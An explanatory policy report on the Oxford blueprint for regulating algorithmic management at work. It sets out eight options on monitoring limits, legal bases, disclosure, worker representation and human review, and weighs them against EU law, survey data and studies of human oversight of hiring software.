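# The Oxford blueprint for regulating algorithmic management, by Adams-Prassl, Silberman and colleagues

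## What problem does the blueprint address, and who wrote it?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to collect data on workers and to make or support decisions about hiring, tasks, pay, discipline or dismissal. In April 2023, five members of a University of Oxford research project published *Regulating algorithmic management* (Adams-Prassl et al., 2023) in the *European Labour Law Journal*. They identified two gaps in the law and proposed eight policy options to fill them, which they called a blueprint. In June 2026, the team restated the options, with examples from the law of several countries, in *Regulating AI at Work* (the 2026 brief), a policy document under the name of the project's leader, Adams-Prassl.

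### What counts as algorithmic management, and how common it is

The definition of algorithmic management in the 2026 brief has two parts, and meeting either is enough. The first is collecting or creating information to organise, monitor, supervise or evaluate people's work or behaviour. An application that measures productivity with wearable devices meets this part, even if no one ever acts on the readings. The second is using such information in decisions about working conditions, whether the software decides alone or only helps a person to decide. Examples are decisions about who gets work, pay, hours, promotion and dismissal. Adams-Prassl gives the example of BT Group, a telecommunications company whose mobile repair and maintenance workers helped design an algorithm it built to allocate their jobs. The system matched jobs to people more accurately and saved money, and the workers kept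 some say over their schedules. The team offers this as an example of the practice going well, so it objects to particular uses of the software and to the lack of rules for them.

The definition is broad: it covers information that does not identify anyone, and software that follows fixed rules as well as systems that learn from data. Both points matter for determining which existing laws apply. Algorithmic management began in the gig economy, where apps assign rides and deliveries, and has since spread to shops, warehouses and healthcare.

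Estimates of how common algorithmic management is depend on what they count. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy states, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries for its December 2025 policy brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* It asked about 15 uses of software: four for instructing workers (such as allocating schedules), seven for monitoring them (such as tracking work speed, location, or the tone of calls and emails) and four for evaluating them (such as setting targets or sanctioning poor performance). A firm counted as an adopter if it used software in at least one of these ways. On that measure, 90 per cent of firms in the United States use algorithmic management, compared with an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan.

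The OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition, which counts a firm even if it has only a tool for tracking working hours. Fewer firms have the tools that can hurt workers most. In the four European countries, 35 per cent of firms had a tool for evaluating workers, and across all six countries, 14 per cent had one for sanctioning poor performance. The exception is the United States, where more than three-quarters of managers said their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools.

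A newer survey, a Flash Eurobarometer, found in October 2026 that 42 per cent of small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies in the EU use AI or algorithmic management, according to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026). Flash Eurobarometers are among the EU's regular opinion polls. This one counted AI and algorithmic management together, so the total includes firms whose only system is a chatbot for customers. Customer service was the most common use, at 47 per cent, ahead of monitoring performance and productivity at 36 per cent and logistics, planning and staff scheduling at 30 per cent. EUbusiness gives the 36 per cent as a share of all the companies interviewed, but The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives all three figures as shares of the companies that already use the tools. The Brussels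 Times must be right, since 47 per cent of all companies cannot use AI for customer service if only 42 per cent use it at all. About 15 per cent of the companies surveyed therefore monitor performance in this way. Companies described only 2 per cent of decisions as fully automated, so most of what the blueprint would regulate, at least in firms of this size, is software that informs a person who then decides.

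### The project and its authors

The blueprint came from iManage, an Oxford project that ran from April 2021 to March 2026 and was funded by the European Research Council, the EU's funding body for frontier research. According to the University of Oxford's *iMANAGE*, the project started from the premise that automation had begun to replace bosses but was receiving little attention in employment law. The project aimed to produce the first systematic account of algorithmic management, examine its implications for legal regulation, and develop concrete solutions. The team held an international conference in early summer 2022, then took a draft of the blueprint to a workshop with policymakers. The project's report in CORDIS, *Rethinking Employment Law for a world of Algorithmic Management*, lists among the guests members of the European Parliament and representatives of the European Commission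 and the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, who led the project, is a professor of law at Oxford. Halefom Abraha, now at Utrecht University, studied how EU member states have used their power to write special data protection rules for employment. Aislinn Kelly-Lyth worked on algorithmic discrimination and is now a barrister. Sangh Rakshita researched algorithmic management at Oxford's Bonavero Institute of Human Rights and is writing a doctorate at Tilburg on discrimination by algorithms in public administration. The fifth author is M. Six Silberman. All five also edited the special issue that included the article, as Adams-Prassl, Abraha and colleagues (2023) note in *Guest Editorial*, though the article went through peer review.

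Silberman came to the project from computing and the trade union movement. In 2008 Silberman co-founded Turkopticon, and was its lead developer until 2020. The system lets workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rate the clients who hire them, about whom they otherwise have little information. From 2015 to 2020 Silberman worked for IG Metall, the German manufacturing union, on crowdwork, meaning jobs that online platforms hand out to a large pool of people. The post involved organising workers, coordinating research and advising legislators in Europe and North America. Silberman also advises the International Trade Union Confederation, and readers may reasonably bear in mind these years of work on behalf of workers.

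### How the two gaps arise

In the abstract of the 2023 article, the authors describe the first gap as worsening privacy harms and information asymmetries, and the second as a loss of human agency.

Employers have always kept files on their staff, but according to the team, they can now collect data almost constantly and use software to draw conclusions from it about people who never supplied any. Adams-Prassl explains this in *Regulating Algorithmic Management* (2023), a post for the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research body. If an employer holds detailed records on its current workers, a system can look for traits that go together with joining a union, then flag job applicants who share them. The applicants gave the employer nothing beyond an ordinary application, and the workers whose data made the inference possible may never learn of it. Lawyers call this a relational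 privacy harm, because one person's data exposes another. Adams-Prassl writes that such software is already on the market, but he names no product in the post.

Constant measurement can also wear people down. The 2026 brief links it to stress and a blurring of work and private life. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), two labour law scholars outside the team, cite a study by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions. The study found that algorithmic performance monitoring is associated with more job strain and exhaustion. The association doesn't show how much of the strain comes from the software and how much from the sort of workplace that buys it.

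The same data shifts power towards employers. An employer that knows how fast each person works, and when, has information that workers lack when they negotiate pay or shifts. Workers often do not know what data the employer collects or how it affects decisions. Even those who obtain the data may be unable to analyse it, which makes it hard for them to find out whether a system has treated them unfairly.

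Loss of human agency is the less familiar idea, and it concerns managers as much as workers. Adams-Prassl's post for IFOW describes workers at a large online retailer who said the company had sacked them for trying to form a union. The company's defence was that its local managers neither understood nor controlled the system that had fired the workers. If that was true, nobody on the site had made the decision or could justify it. Employment law assumes that someone exercises the employer's powers and can answer for how they do it. In Britain, for example, every employment contract contains an implied duty of mutual trust and confidence, which is difficult to enforce against an employer whose own managers cannot say why someone lost their job.

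Buying software from outside vendors makes this worse. Many employers pay companies to check applicants for criminal records through automated searches of large databases. Adams-Prassl notes that the reports frequently contain errors, such as attaching one person's record to another, and receive little or no manual review before they reach the employer. When an applicant loses a job this way, the vendor made the mistake but the employer made the rejection, so each has a partial excuse. Managers may also misjudge what a purchased system can do and how it fails, and so make worse decisions with it. Aloisi and De Stefano would keep the employer responsible regardless of who supplied the software, and would also hold the vendor accountable for the software's flaws.

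Managers' own reports support the blueprint's claims about accountability more firmly than its claims about managers' loss of control over their work. In the OECD survey, 60 per cent of managers said the tools improved the quality of their decisions, and one reason they gave was greater autonomy, which is close to the opposite of a loss of agency. Yet 28 per cent of managers at firms with such tools said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, the most common complaint, and 27 per cent could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations. Managers may well feel better equipped and still be unable to explain a given result.

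### Why the authors find existing law insufficient

Europe already has laws that touch on algorithmic management, but the team argues that each has a different purpose and leaves out part of the problem.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the processing of personal data in the EU, mainly gives rights to the person the data is about. It is therefore poorly suited to harms that fall on a group, or on a person about whom a system infers something from other people's data. The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data, although an employer can use anonymous figures from a whole warehouse to set a pace that every worker there must keep. Adams-Prassl also points to weaknesses in how the GDPR deals with inaccurate processing and with consent, which an employee can seldom refuse freely. The GDPR does restrict some fully automated decisions, but with exceptions. Aloisi and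 De Stefano similarly argue that a system can comply with every data protection rule and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules, because privacy law has no standard for a fair workload.

The EU AI Act was still a draft when the blueprint appeared, so the team's criticism of the final text comes from the 2026 brief. The Act classes most AI systems for managing workers as "high-risk", which brings duties on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Adams-Prassl argues that the Act, as product safety law, checks whether a system is sound as a product, while much of the harm at work depends on how an employer uses it. He also argues that it gives the people affected few meaningful rights and leaves out some simpler software because it applies only to what it defines as AI. The OECD also notes that the Act covers only a subset of algorithmic management tools.

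Most of these duties also do not apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The date for high-risk AI embedded in products is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade association. The Platform Work Directive, a 2024 law, has rules specifically for algorithmic management but protects only people who work through digital labour platforms.

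Discrimination law applies to every employer and every kind of software. According to the 2026 brief, the practical difficulty is that a claim comes after the harm and the claimant needs evidence. A rejected applicant usually sees the rejection but not the scoring behind it.

Kelly-Lyth, who co-wrote the blueprint, is far more confident about the substance of discrimination law. In *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (2023), a separate article in the same special issue, she calls existing European law "remarkably robust". She argues that most of its gaps predate algorithms, that judges can resolve many of the apparently new questions by careful reasoning, and that policymakers should reinforce equality law rather than reform it.

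Her confidence comes from the legal definitions. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on the ground of a protected characteristic such as sex. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Kelly-Lyth (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination*, a set of slides on litigation, stresses that direct discrimination in Europe requires no intention, whereas the nearest American equivalent requires intention or an explicit classification. A European employer therefore cannot defend itself by pointing out that software has no motives. The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination matters because an employer can justify indirect discrimination as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim, but has almost no defence to direct discrimination. Lawyers had mostly treated biased algorithms as indirect discrimination,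 but Kelly-Lyth, Adams-Prassl and the computer scientist Reuben Binns argued in an earlier article that some discriminate directly. For example, a hiring tool that marked applicants down for being pregnant would discriminate directly, and the employer could not justify it by showing that it predicted attendance accurately.

This is compatible with the blueprint because the two gaps do not concern unequal treatment. An employer may track every warehouse worker's movements to the second without discriminating against anyone, and a dismissal that no manager can explain may be wrong for reasons unrelated to sex or race. Equality law was not written for either case, however well it works within its own field. Adams-Prassl likewise writes in a post for IFOW that calling for new rules in some areas does not imply that the existing ones are failing. Kelly-Lyth points claimants to the GDPR's right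 to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, which they can use to find out what a system did. The stronger disclosure duties proposed in the blueprint would give them more information without changing the definition of discrimination.

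## What could employers monitor, and what would they have to disclose?

The first four options in the blueprint cover what data employers may collect, on what legal basis, and whom they must tell. In the abstract of the 2023 article, Adams-Prassl et al. describe them as red lines, purpose limitations, and information rights for individuals and groups. The detailed wording comes from the 2026 brief.

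### Option 1: bans on some kinds of monitoring

Option 1 contains two bans. The first depends on where and when monitoring happens. Employers could not monitor workers away from work or outside working hours, including during breaks. Inside the workplace, they could not monitor private spaces such as bathrooms, or private conversations. The ban is strictest for conversations with worker representatives, which employers could not monitor in any circumstances.

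Some of these limits have precedents. The Australian state of New South Wales forbids employers to watch staff in changing rooms and bathrooms. *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017) concerned a man whose employer dismissed him after monitoring his online messages. The European Court of Human Rights held that states have a positive obligation to protect employees' private life from monitoring by employers, which means they must act, for example through their laws and courts. Judges must still weigh each case under that obligation. Option 1 would settle some cases in advance, so a worker would not have to prove that a camera in a changing room was disproportionate.

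The second ban depends on the employer's purpose. Employers could not use data to manipulate workers emotionally or psychologically, to predict whether they will exercise their legal rights, or to persuade them not to. The main example of such a right is the right to organise. Adams-Prassl's post for IFOW gives the example of an employer working out who is about to exercise a legal right in order to dismiss them first. The ban also covers "other context-specific harmful purposes", which legislators would have to define before employers could know what is forbidden.

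This second ban covers non-personal data because an employer can do these things without identifying anyone. Suppose a retailer uses staff turnover, overtime and anonymous survey answers to rank its shops by the likelihood of a union drive, then sends managers to the top ten to argue against unionising. If the data does not identify anyone, the GDPR does not apply, yet the campaign affects every worker in those shops.

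A ban limited to personal data would also invite disputes about what counts as personal. In an OECD survey of managers at EU firms, 69 per cent said their algorithmic systems did not process workers' personal data. Gaudio and Nogarede (2025), in *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond*, consider this very unlikely, given how broadly the GDPR defines the term. The EU's proposed Digital Omnibus could also narrow the definition by making it depend on whether the company concerned can itself identify the person. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* raises the question of whether employers that use outside suppliers could then claim that their employees' data is not personal.

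The EU AI Act already bans AI systems that infer emotions at work, and biometric systems that infer trade union membership. Those bans cover specific technologies, and the retailer in the example uses neither. The weakness of a ban based on purpose is that the purpose is hard to prove. Turnover figures also help with staffing, and an employer that uses them against a union is unlikely to write that down.

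Option 1 does not stop an employer from monitoring workers continuously during an ordinary shift, so any limit on this in the blueprint has to come from option 2. *Bargaining over Workers' Data Rights* (Abraha, 2024), a guide for unions by one of the blueprint's authors, recommends banning continuous monitoring unless it is strictly necessary for health, safety, security or the protection of property.

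### Option 2: fewer legal bases

An employer that processes personal data needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases. For algorithmic management, option 2 would keep three of them:

- The system is "intrinsically connected to and strictly necessary for" performing the employment contract, or for steps towards entering into one.
- The system is necessary to comply with a legal obligation.
- The system is necessary to protect someone's vital interests.

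Consent, legitimate interests and public interest would no longer be available.

Consent is valid under the GDPR only if people understand how their data is processed and can refuse freely. Abraha (2023), in *Regulating algorithmic employment decisions through data protection law*, argues that neither condition holds at work, because workers struggle to follow what complex systems do with their data and the employer has power over them. European regulators wrote in 2017 that workers can hardly ever freely give, refuse or withdraw consent. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *Regulating Algorithmic Management in the Platform Work Directive* (2023) cites *Bărbulescu* for the same point, but that case was about monitoring, so the regulators' guidance is more direct authority.

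Employers still rely on consent in practice, according to Abraha. The GDPR leaves room for this because its restriction on fully automated decisions has an exception for explicit consent. Some national data protection authorities have ruled that employers need applicants' consent to shortlist them automatically, but people who want the job are unlikely to refuse.

The legitimate interests basis lets a company process data for its own purposes unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh them. Abraha objects that employers define those purposes themselves, and can then argue that almost any monitoring serves those purposes. In 2023, an administrative court in Hannover allowed Amazon to monitor individual warehouse workers constantly. It held that the company had a legitimate interest in using the data to organise work in real time and to decide on training, feedback and appraisals.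 The regional data protection authority, which had found the monitoring unlawful, appealed. Gaudio and Nogarede point out that the French regulator fined Amazon €32 million in December 2023 over its management of warehouse workers. The same regulation led to opposite results for the same company, though the two systems may have differed in detail.

The case for excluding public interest is less developed. Abraha calls both public interest and legitimate interests legally ambiguous, but gives no separate argument for excluding public interest. Excluding it would mainly affect public employers, which could no longer justify tracking a nurse or a teacher by citing the value of the service.

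Option 2 also adds a proportionality test, which requires that the system be capable of achieving its goal in a proportionate manner. Some products would fail this test because they do not work. In his IFOW post, Adams-Prassl warns about promises that software can precisely measure job candidates' teamwork from a two-minute video.

It is unclear whether option 2 covers systems that run on anonymous data. The proposed rule applies to the "deployment and operation" of a system, which would include them, but Adams-Prassl explains it as a rule about processing personal data. If it covers only personal data, an employer could still use anonymous data to set the pace of a whole warehouse without any of the three legal bases.

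### Option 3: notice to each worker

Under option 3, an employer would have to tell people about its systems at three points: as early as technically feasible in the application process, when it offers a contract, and regularly during employment. Regularly means at least once a year, as well as whenever the risk changes or the worker asks. Adams-Prassl lists eleven items that a notice could include, which fall into four groups:

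- **The systems:** which ones exist, what they are for, and who supplies or operates them if it is an outside company.
- **How they work:** their inputs and criteria, the logic and weightings they apply, and their outputs.
- **Consequences and human involvement:** how decisions may affect the worker, and which people take part, with what competence and authority.
- **Remedies:** the worker's rights to information, review and challenge, other routes for complaint, and contact details for the authorities.

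Abraha points out that the GDPR's duty to explain the logic of automated decisions is certain to apply only when the decisions are fully automated and have significant effects. The Austrian regulator and a court in Amsterdam have extended the duty to some other decisions, but EU-level guidance treats explaining those only as good practice. Option 3 would also cover scores and recommendations that a manager then uses, which matters because so few decisions are fully automated.

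Eleven items are too many for one document that every worker is supposed to read. Notices must be concise and in plain language, yet they must include "all inputs, criteria, variables, correlations, and parameters", and a machine-learning system can have millions of parameters. The list also applies to each system, so a firm with ten tools, which is common in the United States, would have to provide 110 entries, or 83 if it gave the three items on remedies only once. Too much detail can defeat the purpose of disclosure. Abraha cites research by Stein et al. (2023) in which Uber answered drivers' requests for their data with 26 raw files each.

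Legislators could shorten the notice, because the listed items are only ones it "could include". Option 4 also lets worker representatives request information from the same list beyond what individuals received, which implies that the individual notice is incomplete. In his IFOW post, Adams-Prassl argues that collective channels allow expertise to build up where individuals would be overwhelmed. A brief notice for everyone and a full record for representatives could therefore work, though less well where workers have no representatives. Even in Germany, only about 45 per cent of workers have a works council, the elected body that represents staff in a workplace, according to Gaudio and Nogarede.

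Disclosure also helps only if workers can act on it. Dubal (2025), in *Data Laws at Work*, observes that scholars tend to assume workers with access to their data could challenge a machine's mistakes as they would a human manager's, through litigation, consultation or bargaining. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung report by Gaudio and Nogarede offers some support for that assumption. It found that the right of access is one of the few GDPR rights that are well enforced at work, and that workers have used it to gather evidence for disputes. But those workers requested their own data, so the finding is weaker evidence that annual notices about systems would help.

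### Option 4: information and claims for representatives

Option 4 would give worker representatives all the system-level information that individuals receive, on an ongoing basis, and answers to further requests within a month. They could obtain machine-readable data about individual workers who consent. They could also sue the employer, or complain to data protection authorities, on behalf of groups of workers. National law would decide who counts as a representative.

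The right to bring collective claims is a response to how rarely individuals complain. Bavaria's data protection authority received fewer than five workplace complaints per 100,000 workers in 2024, according to Gaudio and Nogarede. The GDPR already allows organisations to represent people, but Gaudio and Nogarede's study of ten countries found this provision has had little or no practical effect.

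Under option 4, a worker's consent is grounds for passing data to representatives, although under option 2 it is not grounds for the employer's own processing. The difference in power justifies most of this contrast, because an employer can dismiss or discipline a worker who refuses, while a union or works council ordinarily can't. Workers who refuse their representatives therefore risk little more than their colleagues' displeasure. Requiring consent also protects workers who do not trust their representatives, and it could remove an employer's excuse for withholding data. Abraha notes that the law leaves unclear how far an employer can cite data protection to refuse a works council's request for information.

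Consent must also be informed, and workers who do not understand what data the employer's systems hold cannot give informed consent to sharing it. A more serious problem is that the employer, which holds the data, would normally need to know who had consented before releasing it. It would then have a list of people who probably trust the union, and workers might refuse consent for fear of being on it. Option 1 would forbid the employer to use the list to predict union activity, but would not stop it from having the list. An independent body could keep the names from the employer by recording consent and handling the transfer.

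Abraha also offers a different safeguard in the guide for unions. Representatives should receive only the personal data they need to fulfil or supervise obligations under national law or collective agreements. This rule would not require workers to reveal whether they support the union.

### Would BT's software pass?

Adams-Prassl presents BT's task-allocation software as a good example of algorithmic management, but does not test it against the blueprint's options. The analysis below is this report's own, and relies on the description of the system in *Understanding the implications of artificial intelligence on field service operations* (Wang, Skeete and Owusu, 2022).

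BT has more than 20,000 field engineers, and each job needs particular skills. The software matches engineers to jobs and revises the schedule during the day. Some parts of the company give priority to every job the software assigns, while others do so only for the first job of the day and then let engineers choose from recommendations. For non-urgent work, an app gives each engineer a ranked list based on past jobs, their outcomes and notes about them. Engineers can also swap jobs, but the software filters out some choices as inefficient.

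Wang and colleagues report that absence for mental health reasons fell by 36 per cent and productivity rose by 10 per cent. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of either change the app caused. Owusu also worked for BT. The study's four formal interviews were with programme leads, so the engineers' views are largely missing.

Option 1 would cause BT little trouble, since allocating repairs is a permitted purpose. The risk is at the start and end of the working day. Some engineers travel from home to collect parts, and an app that kept recording their location after the last job would break the ban on monitoring outside work.

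**Option 2** is much harder to satisfy. No law requires BT to use the software and nobody's life depends on it, so it would have to be strictly necessary for the engineers' employment contracts. On a literal reading it is not, because engineers previously had their own tools and spreadsheets and could presumably still repair lines with them, though less efficiently. BT could not rely on its legitimate interest in saving money or on the engineers' consent, even if they liked the app. This reading rules out any useful but dispensable tool, including the team's own example of good practice.

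On a looser reading, only the task has to be necessary, not the tool. BT has to tell its engineers where to go, and for that it needs to know their skills, location and availability. Software that used no more data than this would pass. The team's praise for BT supports this reading, and so does the separate proportionality test, which would matter much less if only indispensable systems reached it. But the wording supports the literal reading, because it requires the deployment of the system to be strictly necessary.

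The personalised lists might be banned even under the looser reading, since BT could allocate jobs without analysing each engineer's history. Yet those lists help give engineers a choice. Legislators who adopt option 2 should state whether the task or the tool must be necessary. If they leave that to the courts, the same wording could ban either a few abusive systems or most algorithmic management.

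Under **Option 3**, BT could easily disclose the software's purpose and main inputs. Disclosing the weightings would be harder because, as the developers acknowledged, aspects of the model were "black boxes", whose workings people cannot readily trace. A second BT system, which predicts whether a disused phone line will work without a visit from an engineer, shows why such settings matter to workers. A senior developer said that someone responsible for revenue could change a threshold and cause more visits, without the engineers' managers knowing why the workload had grown.

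**Option 4** would entitle the engineers' union to information about how the scheduling software works. If enough engineers consented, the union could also compare their job lists to check for patterns that an engineer could not find in one person's data, such as whether those who turn down recommendations later receive worse jobs.

### Does option 4 meet workers' collective interest?

Patterns of this kind are hard to detect by using individual rights. Calacci and Stein (2023) make a similar objection to data protection law as a whole in *From access to understanding*. They argue that the law concentrates on the privacy of the individual "data subject", while the use of data now often determines the basic conditions of work, especially in the gig economy. They think workers want their data mainly to gain more collective control over their work. They conclude that workplace data should largely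 be governed by co-determination, under which management needs the agreement of worker representatives for some decisions.

Option 4 partly achieves this. Workers can already use individual rights collectively, but the process is laborious. Abraha describes how unions and campaign groups helped Amazon warehouse workers in several European countries file access requests. Under option 4, representatives would receive system-level information without filing a request, and could bring a claim for the whole group.

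Representatives would learn how a system works without gaining any power over it, which still falls short of what Calacci and Stein want. The consultation rights in option 7 would let representatives be heard, but would not necessarily give them a veto.

Access to individual-level data still depends on each worker's consent. If a third of the workforce consents, the union gets data only on that third, probably with its own supporters over-represented, and may miss the pattern it is looking for. Dropping the consent requirement would solve this but reduce workers' privacy. The platform workers who redesigned Uber's driver data with Stein et al. faced a similar conflict between privacy, personal agency and usefulness. Option 4 does not expressly include a duty to give representatives anonymous statistics on the whole workforce, such as how jobs and targets vary between groups. Such a duty would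 provide much of the missing information without requiring anyone's consent.

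## Where must humans be involved, and would that protect workers?

The remaining four options respond to the loss of human agency. In the abstract of their 2023 article, Adams-Prassl, Silberman and colleagues arrange them around a "loop", the process in which software takes in data and produces a decision. Option 5 puts a human in the loop by banning fully automated dismissals. Option 6 puts a human after the loop to review decisions that workers dispute. Option 7 involves worker representatives before the loop, while the employer is still choosing and setting up a system. Option 8 puts people above the loop to assess the whole system's impact each year.

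### One dismissal under the four options

An invented example shows how the options differ. A warehouse uses software that scores workers from 0 to 100 based on how many items they pick and how long they pause between scans. It recommends dismissing anyone whose score stays below 60 for three weeks. One worker averages 57 because a faulty scanner keeps losing its connection, and the software counts the gaps as idle time. A manager approves the dismissal after six seconds, having approved all 39 earlier recommendations that year just as quickly.

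Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as losing a job. An employer would reply that a manager made the decision, so it did not rest solely on software.

The Court of Justice of the EU weakened that defence in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated how likely people were to repay their debts, and a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants would have no way to get their score explained, because the bank could not explain it and the agency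 would not have to.

Adams-Prassl reads the judgment as covering any human decision-maker who draws strongly on an automated output. That reading goes slightly beyond the facts of the case, which involved two separate companies, whereas in the warehouse the same employer runs the software and employs the manager. But the reasoning still seems to apply, because a manager who approves 40 out of 40 recommendations, each within seconds, contributes almost nothing to the outcome.

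Even if the dismissal counts as automated, Article 22 allows it when the worker has explicitly consented, a law authorises it, or it is necessary for a contract. **Option 5** would remove these exceptions for dismissals and require "meaningful human involvement". The 2026 brief does not define "meaningful", so legislators would have to decide whether six seconds is enough. The option's ban covers only dismissals, so software could still reject job applicants without human review, or cut a worker's shifts until the job was no longer worth keeping.

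Option 6 would help this worker most directly. It covers decisions that software makes or supports, so it would apply whether or not the manager's approval counted as making the decision. The worker could demand a written explanation, discuss it with a competent person who has authority, and have someone review the decision. Once the worker knew that long pauses had lowered the score, they could use the scanner's fault records to prove the mistake, and the employer would have to correct it.

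Option 6 would do less for a worker who was simply slow. The employer has to correct a decision only if the facts, circumstances or reasons behind it are "erroneous or unlawful", so a decision based on an accurate score against a harsh target could stand. The 2026 brief also does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the manager who approved the dismissal. Aloisi and De Stefano call for independent human review, which would prevent managers from checking their own decisions.

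**Option 7** would apply much earlier. The employer would have to inform and consult worker representatives about buying the software, configuring it, and making any later change likely to affect working conditions, such as raising the threshold from 60 to 65. Representatives could ask in advance what happens to a score when a scanner fails. The employer would have to listen to them but could then go ahead without changing its plans.

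**Option 8** would make the employer look at all 40 dismissals together. The 2026 brief suggests that the yearly assessment cover:

- the system-level information that workers already receive;
- the system's effects and risks, with figures where relevant;
- the safeguards, and whether they work;
- the consultations held, and what the employer changed as a result.

The employer's assessment would cover effects on pay, hours, promotion and safety, and risks such as accidents and psychological strain. A record showing that a manager had approved every recommendation within seconds would be strong evidence that approval was not working as a safeguard. The employer would publish the assessment without confidential technical and commercial details, and give the full version to worker representatives and regulators.

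### Do people correct the software's mistakes?

Option 5 prevents wrongful dismissals only if managers notice bad recommendations and reject them. The best recent evidence on whether people do this comes from hiring.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to shortlist candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The researchers matched work histories for quality, and used names and memberships of student and community groups to signal whether a candidate was white, Black, Asian or Hispanic. Participants did some scenarios alone and others with simulated AI recommendations, which were either neutral or biased towards one group.

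Across 1,526 scenarios, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or neutral AI. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. Previous hiring experience did not appear to make a difference. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant could still be influenced in some conditions.

This was a hard test, because the candidates were similarly qualified and a biased shortlist could look reasonable on its own. The warehouse manager has an easier task, since someone can check whether a scanner is broken. But the manager has to look for the fault, and the screen shows nothing that would prompt them to do so.

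People can also disagree with software often without correcting its bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. One group decided without software. Another had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had.

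The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. Those working alone tended to favour women, while those using the discriminatory system favoured men. But even when the system graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They overrode recommendations partly to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

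A study of real recruitment, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), gives more encouraging results. It analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software suggested candidates, and recruiters could use the list or ignore it. The study compared how often qualified men and women were selected, using a ratio in which 1 means equal rates. The ratio was 0.699 at best for the software's own lists and reached 0.791 once recruiters had assessed them. The fairest results came when recruiters considered the suggestions and then searched the database themselves.

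Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender, which limits how far recruiters can act on their biases. The recruiters also viewed an average of 106 CVs per vacancy, so they saw many alternatives to the software's suggestions. But they chose when to use the software's lists, and those vacancies may have differed from the rest. None of the three studies examined dismissals, where a manager may know the worker personally. Knowing the worker could help the manager spot an error by the software, or give the manager a reason to welcome it.

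Adams-Prassl has become more doubtful about this safeguard. In the University of Oxford's *The algorithmic boss*, he says that a human in the loop may be a good start, "but often it won't work", because it does not necessarily protect people from bias or error. He wants the law to focus instead on humans "before, after and around the loop". The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the Italian and German study, also calls for a shift from individual oversight to a wider system of checks.

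The 2026 brief nevertheless keeps option 5, which is still useful because if a named manager must make each dismissal, an employer cannot claim, as the online retailer did, that its local managers had no control over the system that fired people. Option 5 therefore improves accountability more than accuracy. To improve accuracy, legislators could also require the manager to consult evidence other than the score, hear from the worker, and record reasons before dismissing anyone. Without such requirements, options 6 to 8 must provide most of the protection against mistakes.

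### Is consultation enough?

Several labour lawyers consider consultation too weak. *Collective regulation of algorithmic management* (Adams and Wenckebach, 2023), from the same special issue as the blueprint, argues for extensive co-determination rights because of the power relations involved in algorithmic management, and proposes ways to elaborate and improve the blueprint. Aloisi and De Stefano object that workers gain no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before installation. They want collective bargaining to cover both the system's introduction and its design. Unlike co-determination, bargaining gives a union no legal veto, but the union may be able to threaten a strike.

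Option 7 largely addresses the complaint about timing, because consultation would begin when an employer develops or buys a system, but it does not address the complaint about power. Adams-Prassl responds that information and consultation are a minimum, and he would explicitly extend stronger national rights, such as co-determination, to algorithmic management. German works councils would then have a clearer claim to a veto, while workers in countries without co-determination would still have only a right to be heard. The disagreement is mainly about what rights those workers should have.

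The 2026 brief suggests adding algorithmic management to Directive 2002/14, the EU's general law on informing and consulting employees. That would leave out many small firms, because each member state applies the directive either to businesses with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20.

Consultation can also miss the people it is meant to protect. In the OECD's employer survey, 63 per cent of firms said they consulted workers, but TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* points out that they mainly consulted managers. TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD, so it has an interest in the finding. Its paper also cites evidence from Nordic countries that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions.

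The most direct test of consultation is a laboratory experiment with workers from three German manufacturing firms, reported by Milanez for the OECD in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (2025). Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed how to design a simulated algorithmic management system whose settings affected both productivity and job quality. Milanez found that such consultations can produce agreement on a design that participants believe preserves the productivity gains while improving workers' jobs.

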